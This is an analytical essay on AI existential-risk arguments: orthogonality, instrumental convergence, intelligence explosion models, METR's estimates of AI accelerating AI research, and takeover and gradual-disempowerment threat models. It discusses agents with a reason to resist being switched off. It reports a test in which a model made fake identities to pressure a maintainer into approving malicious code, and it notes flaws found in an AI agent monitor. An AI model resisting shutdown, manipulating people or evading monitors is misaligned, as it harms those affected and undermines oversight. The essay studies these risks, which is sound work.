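To support a risk argument, the premise that AI will far exceed human intelligence has to cover many abilities, because an AI that excels at only one may be harmless. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess and Go better than any human but poses no threat. A machine that outperformed people at everything would satisfy the premise even if there is no single scale of intelligence. A machine that was much better than people at some things and worse at others might also satisfy it, but then whoever makes the argument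 has to specify which abilities matter.

The orthogonality thesis relies on intelligence only in the sense of instrumental rationality. When Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012, he took intelligence to mean roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", as quoted in Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment.

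The strong version is false. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip-making AI captured by a more powerful AI devoted to preserving ecosystems. The captor offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the prisoner adopts its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the prisoner refuses. A clever prisoner agrees, because that leads to more paperclips. The exception isn't very reassuring, since it requires an even more powerful AI that already has a good goal.

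*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that an animal's intelligence is never free of values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible about animals, but their values, such as a crocodile's, need not be ones we would like.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a brilliant AI could have a terrible goal, but not that this is likely, though people sometimes read it that way. Developers choose the training data and rewards, and few customers want an AI with such a goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether training reliably produces the goals developers intend, since this can't be settled by defining intelligence.

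An off switch illustrates instrumental convergence. An agent can't make paperclips, cure diseases or win at Go once it is switched off, so most goals give it a reason to stay on. Suppose an agent can reach 20 outcomes if it stays on and only one if it is switched off. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the 21, there is a 20 in 21 chance, or about 95%, that it has a reason to avoid being switched off. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind.

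The 95% figure comes from weighting all goals equally, much as the no-free-lunch theorems weight all problems equally. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they could aim for a system that finishes one task and then stops. To resist being switched off, an agent must also be able to plan, and its model of the world must include the off switch. A chess engine models only the game, so it doesn't resist being switched off.

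### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis, and they accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. But they argue that each claim is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". The claim about control concerns *general* intelligence, a superhuman version of what people have. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Combining the two claims would use one word in two senses, as in the argument that feathers are light, light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second, and therefore feathers do too.

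Müller and Cannon think that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument makes it doubtful that general intelligence is compatible with any goal. People can reflect on their goals. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

If both claims concern instrumental intelligence, it is hard to explain why the system would be dangerous. A Go program becomes dangerous only if it considers more than the stones on the board, such as its electricity supply and its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They imagine a much-improved AlphaGo that can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and ask why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it would be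 arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for every step of the argument. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change that goal. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and the paperclip maximiser's standard is paperclips. It would therefore switch to ecosystem preservation only if doing so led to more paperclips, which it usually would not. This gives most agents a reason to protect their current goals, which Häggström calls *goal integrity*. The improved AlphaGo could consider the idea that some things matter more than Go, but it would reject the idea as false by its own standard, just as an intelligent person rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese.

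Häggström has the stronger argument. The line between means and ends is not arbitrary, because discovering that a Go program needs electricity concerns means, while doubting whether Go is worth playing concerns ends. One of Müller and Cannon's own examples fits this reply. They contrast a foot soldier, who carries out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general has changed a subordinate goal but still wants to win the war.

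The reply assumes that the AI has one final goal that governs everything it does. Häggström doubts that people have such a goal, and describes how they try out different aims until one suits them. If AI systems trained on human writing have a similar mixture of conflicting aims, reflection could change those aims in ways that are hard to predict. That would make the argument less certain without making the systems safe. Häggström also leaves open whether objective moral truths might motivate an AI, though Hume's side seemed to have the better case.

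The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Müller and Cannon think that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that anyone has given a sound argument that superintelligence would end humanity.

### The intelligence explosion

Much of the case for expecting AI far beyond the human level comes from I. J. Good. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and those could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI.

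The conclusion doesn't follow unless the improvements stay large enough. Suppose each machine designs a successor 20% better than itself. After 38 generations, the latest machine is about 1,000 times as good as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the machines never get more than 46% better than the first.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that the gains do not shrink in this way. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad replies that this and other defences of an explosion rest on growth assumptions without enough support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. The difference matters if intelligence is a cluster of abilities. A machine might design other machines that were excellent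 doctors and lawyers but no better than itself at designing machines, and the process would end there.

Thorstad is also unconvinced by Bostrom's examples of how people or machines might put great effort into improving AI. Many give a plausible description of rapid improvement but no evidence that it will happen. Others restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that we might be only one software insight away from an intelligence explosion.

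Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he says that billions of people have lived and none has designed an intelligence greater than their own without help. He thinks human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation rather than in brains. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that our environment is currently "acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence".

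The billions of failures are weak evidence, because hardly any of those people tried, and none could copy their own brain and experiment on the copies. But Chollet's point about civilisation exposes a gap in Good's argument. Good compared his machine with any individual man, "however clever", but thousands of people design today's AI, using chip factories, laboratories and one another's published work. A machine could be cleverer than each of them and still be slower at designing AI than all of them together. Its developers might make up the difference by running many copies, if they had enough chips.

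### A growth model and its scale

A simple equation makes the disagreement about growth more precise. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI, which does the research that produces its successors, and suppose that

dI/dt = I^β

The exponent β determines how much faster research goes as the AI improves. If I starts at 1, the equation has these solutions:

| β | Intelligence at time t | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 |
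|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | eᵗ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

When β is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When β is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When β is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite time, which is t = 1 when β is 2. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to limit growth before then.

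The value of β depends on a race between research effort and difficulty. Suppose that doubling I multiplies the research effort by 2ᵃ, but makes each further 1% improvement 2ᵈ times as hard. Then

β = 1 + a − d

An explosion in this sense requires a to be larger than d. Thorstad emphasises that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Such evidence suggests that d is well above zero, but it doesn't show that d is larger than a, because until now the number of researchers has not depended much on how good the product was at research.

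A deeper problem is that the shape of the curve depends on the scale for I. Measuring systems by the natural logarithm of I instead of I keeps them in the same order but changes the curve. When β is 1, I grows exponentially, but ln I equals t, which is a straight line. So one person could describe the same machines as improving ever faster and another as improving steadily.

With β = 2, the logarithm of I still goes to infinity at t = 1. But the scale 1 − 1/I, which ranks systems in the same order, turns this curve into a straight line that rises from 0 to 1. If we know only how systems rank, we cannot say whether progress is explosive, slowing or steady. This is Lewis's objection to the existing measures of capability, and it applies equally to predictions of an explosion and to claims that AI has stalled.

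The scale used to measure intelligence doesn't affect when machines pass particular milestones. If AI went from replacing one researcher to replacing all of them within a month, that would be sudden on any scale.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The work AI does in AI research is better to measure than intelligence itself because it can be counted in researchers and days. The main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

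Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that the company's public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that its unreleased models rule this out.

The problem of scale still partly affects this measurement. If the same real improvement now added twice as many points as it did two years ago, the rate of progress would seem to have doubled when it had not changed.

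Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, converts the estimate into labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithmic progress must have tripled to double the total, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

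algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra first gets a range of about four to nine times. She then raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, tripling that progress would take only about five times as much labour. If labour counted for one third, it would take 27 times as much. The staff's figure is a subjective impression, and people who use a tool all day may misjudge how much it helps.

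METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Yet Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. One reason may be that, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

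A speed-up in AI progress does not yet amount to an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence that better AI provides more labour is now much stronger. The link from labour to total effort is less certain. The pace of progress has roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, which refutes the view that computing power already strictly limits research. Computing power could still become the limit later, particularly if some new algorithms work only in larger models.

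Davidson concludes that an explosion still might or might not happen. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are more confident, and all now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI and employ the best human researchers in the world. This definition doesn't rely on any scale of intelligence.

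Anthropic defines one of its safety thresholds in a similar way. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra believes the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such thresholds can reveal fast progress, but not what an AI would do with its abilities.

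### From intelligence to power

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. They treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. In their view, an AI with no hands could still earn or steal money online, pay or deceive people into working for it, and invent technologies nobody had foreseen. They think we can expect to lose without knowing the AI's plan, just as someone playing the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

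Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish ability from power, which also depends on money, access and permission. They expect chance to limit how well any system can forecast political events, and they doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Companies can also monitor AI systems and restrict what they may do.

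Some of this dispute comes from the definitions. If intelligence includes the ability to steer the world, a vastly more intelligent agent will almost automatically be powerful. Under that definition, however, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI would be weak evidence of vast intelligence, because proving theorems requires very little steering of the world. If intelligence means skill at problems like proving theorems, the evidence for superhuman AI is much better, but the claim that intelligence leads to power needs a separate argument.

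The chess comparison has a similar weakness. Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent. With only a king, it could not win, however well it played. Likewise, the cleverest people rarely run countries. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that differences in intelligence among people are very small compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees have no say in what happens to their forests. This is a fair reply, but human power over chimpanzees also depends on tools and knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. An AI would inherit that knowledge from us, but people would still control the factories and armies.

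Some recent events count against relying on controls. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic, reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, although OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use.

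These cases show that a model may try to manipulate people and that safeguards can fail, but they are far from showing that a model could defeat governments. Whether superior intelligence is enough to gain power depends on what the AI starts with and how well people defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish intelligence from power, but their argument becomes less reassuring as companies voluntarily give AI systems money, computer access and responsibility.

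### Arguments without general intelligence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaces "intelligence" with a list of abilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The systems that worry him outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and they understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect what they can do.

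Carlsmith then estimates the probability of each step towards a catastrophe by 2070, given the steps before it. It must be feasible to build such systems (65%), and people must have strong incentives to build them (80%). Building safe ones must be much harder than building unsafe ones that seem attractive (40%). Some systems must then seek power in harmful ways (65%), this must lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity (40%), and that outcome must be a catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%.

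He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps tends to give a small result. But this approach lets people who disagree say which number they think is wrong. It also doesn't require deciding whether the systems are AGI, so the argument would still apply to an AI that was superb at hacking and strategy but hopeless at music.

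The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether a superintelligence has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a large collection of AI services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a chip or training another service. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including speeding up AI research, but no single system would need a long-term goal of its own. This resembles the switchboard of 10,000 programs, except that some of the services create new ones.

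Drexler's model weakens the classic argument, because instrumental convergence applies to agents with goals. But other dangers remain. For example, a dictator could order superhuman weapons designs from obedient services. The model also only partly describes current AI. Companies do give systems limited tasks, but they increasingly sell broad agents that plan long projects. Customers who don't want to coordinate 50 services themselves will pay for an agent to do it.

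*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Some states funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, many more governments could be in that position. Each company that replaces its staff with AI may be acting sensibly, and any that refused would lose out to competitors.

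This argument requires machines that do most jobs more cheaply than people, but they don't need to have goals or be better than the best experts. It is close to Gubrud's 1997 warning. Its weakest assumption is that people would fail to respond while they still had votes and property. A slow change would give them time to tax AI companies or share out ownership, although those who profit most would have growing influence over whether that happens.

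The table shows how the arguments fare if intelligence is a cluster of abilities rather than a single quantity.

| Argument | Does it survive? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | Yes | Only the ability to choose means to ends |
| Instrumental convergence | Yes | An agent that plans and knows what could stop it |
| Explosion of general intelligence | Not as it stands | Evidence that skill at AI research brings other abilities with it |
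| Explosion of AI research | Yes | Research effort that grows faster than the difficulty |
| The more intelligent agent wins | Not as a general rule | An advantage in the abilities and resources that decide the conflict |
| Classic argument as a whole | In a narrower form | Superhuman ability at the tasks that bring power |
| Carlsmith's argument | Yes | The listed abilities in systems that seek power |
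| Misuse of Drexler's services | Yes | A person or group with harmful aims |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | AI that is cheaper than people at most work |

How much warning people would get also depends on how closely an AI's abilities are correlated. If they rise together, an AI that becomes superhuman at research will soon be superhuman at persuasion and strategy as well. If they are nearly independent, the dangerous ones may arrive years apart, leaving time to prepare for each. But people could not then infer from a system's failure in one area that it was weak in others. A system that cannot remember what happened the day before might still be able to break into a power station's computer network.
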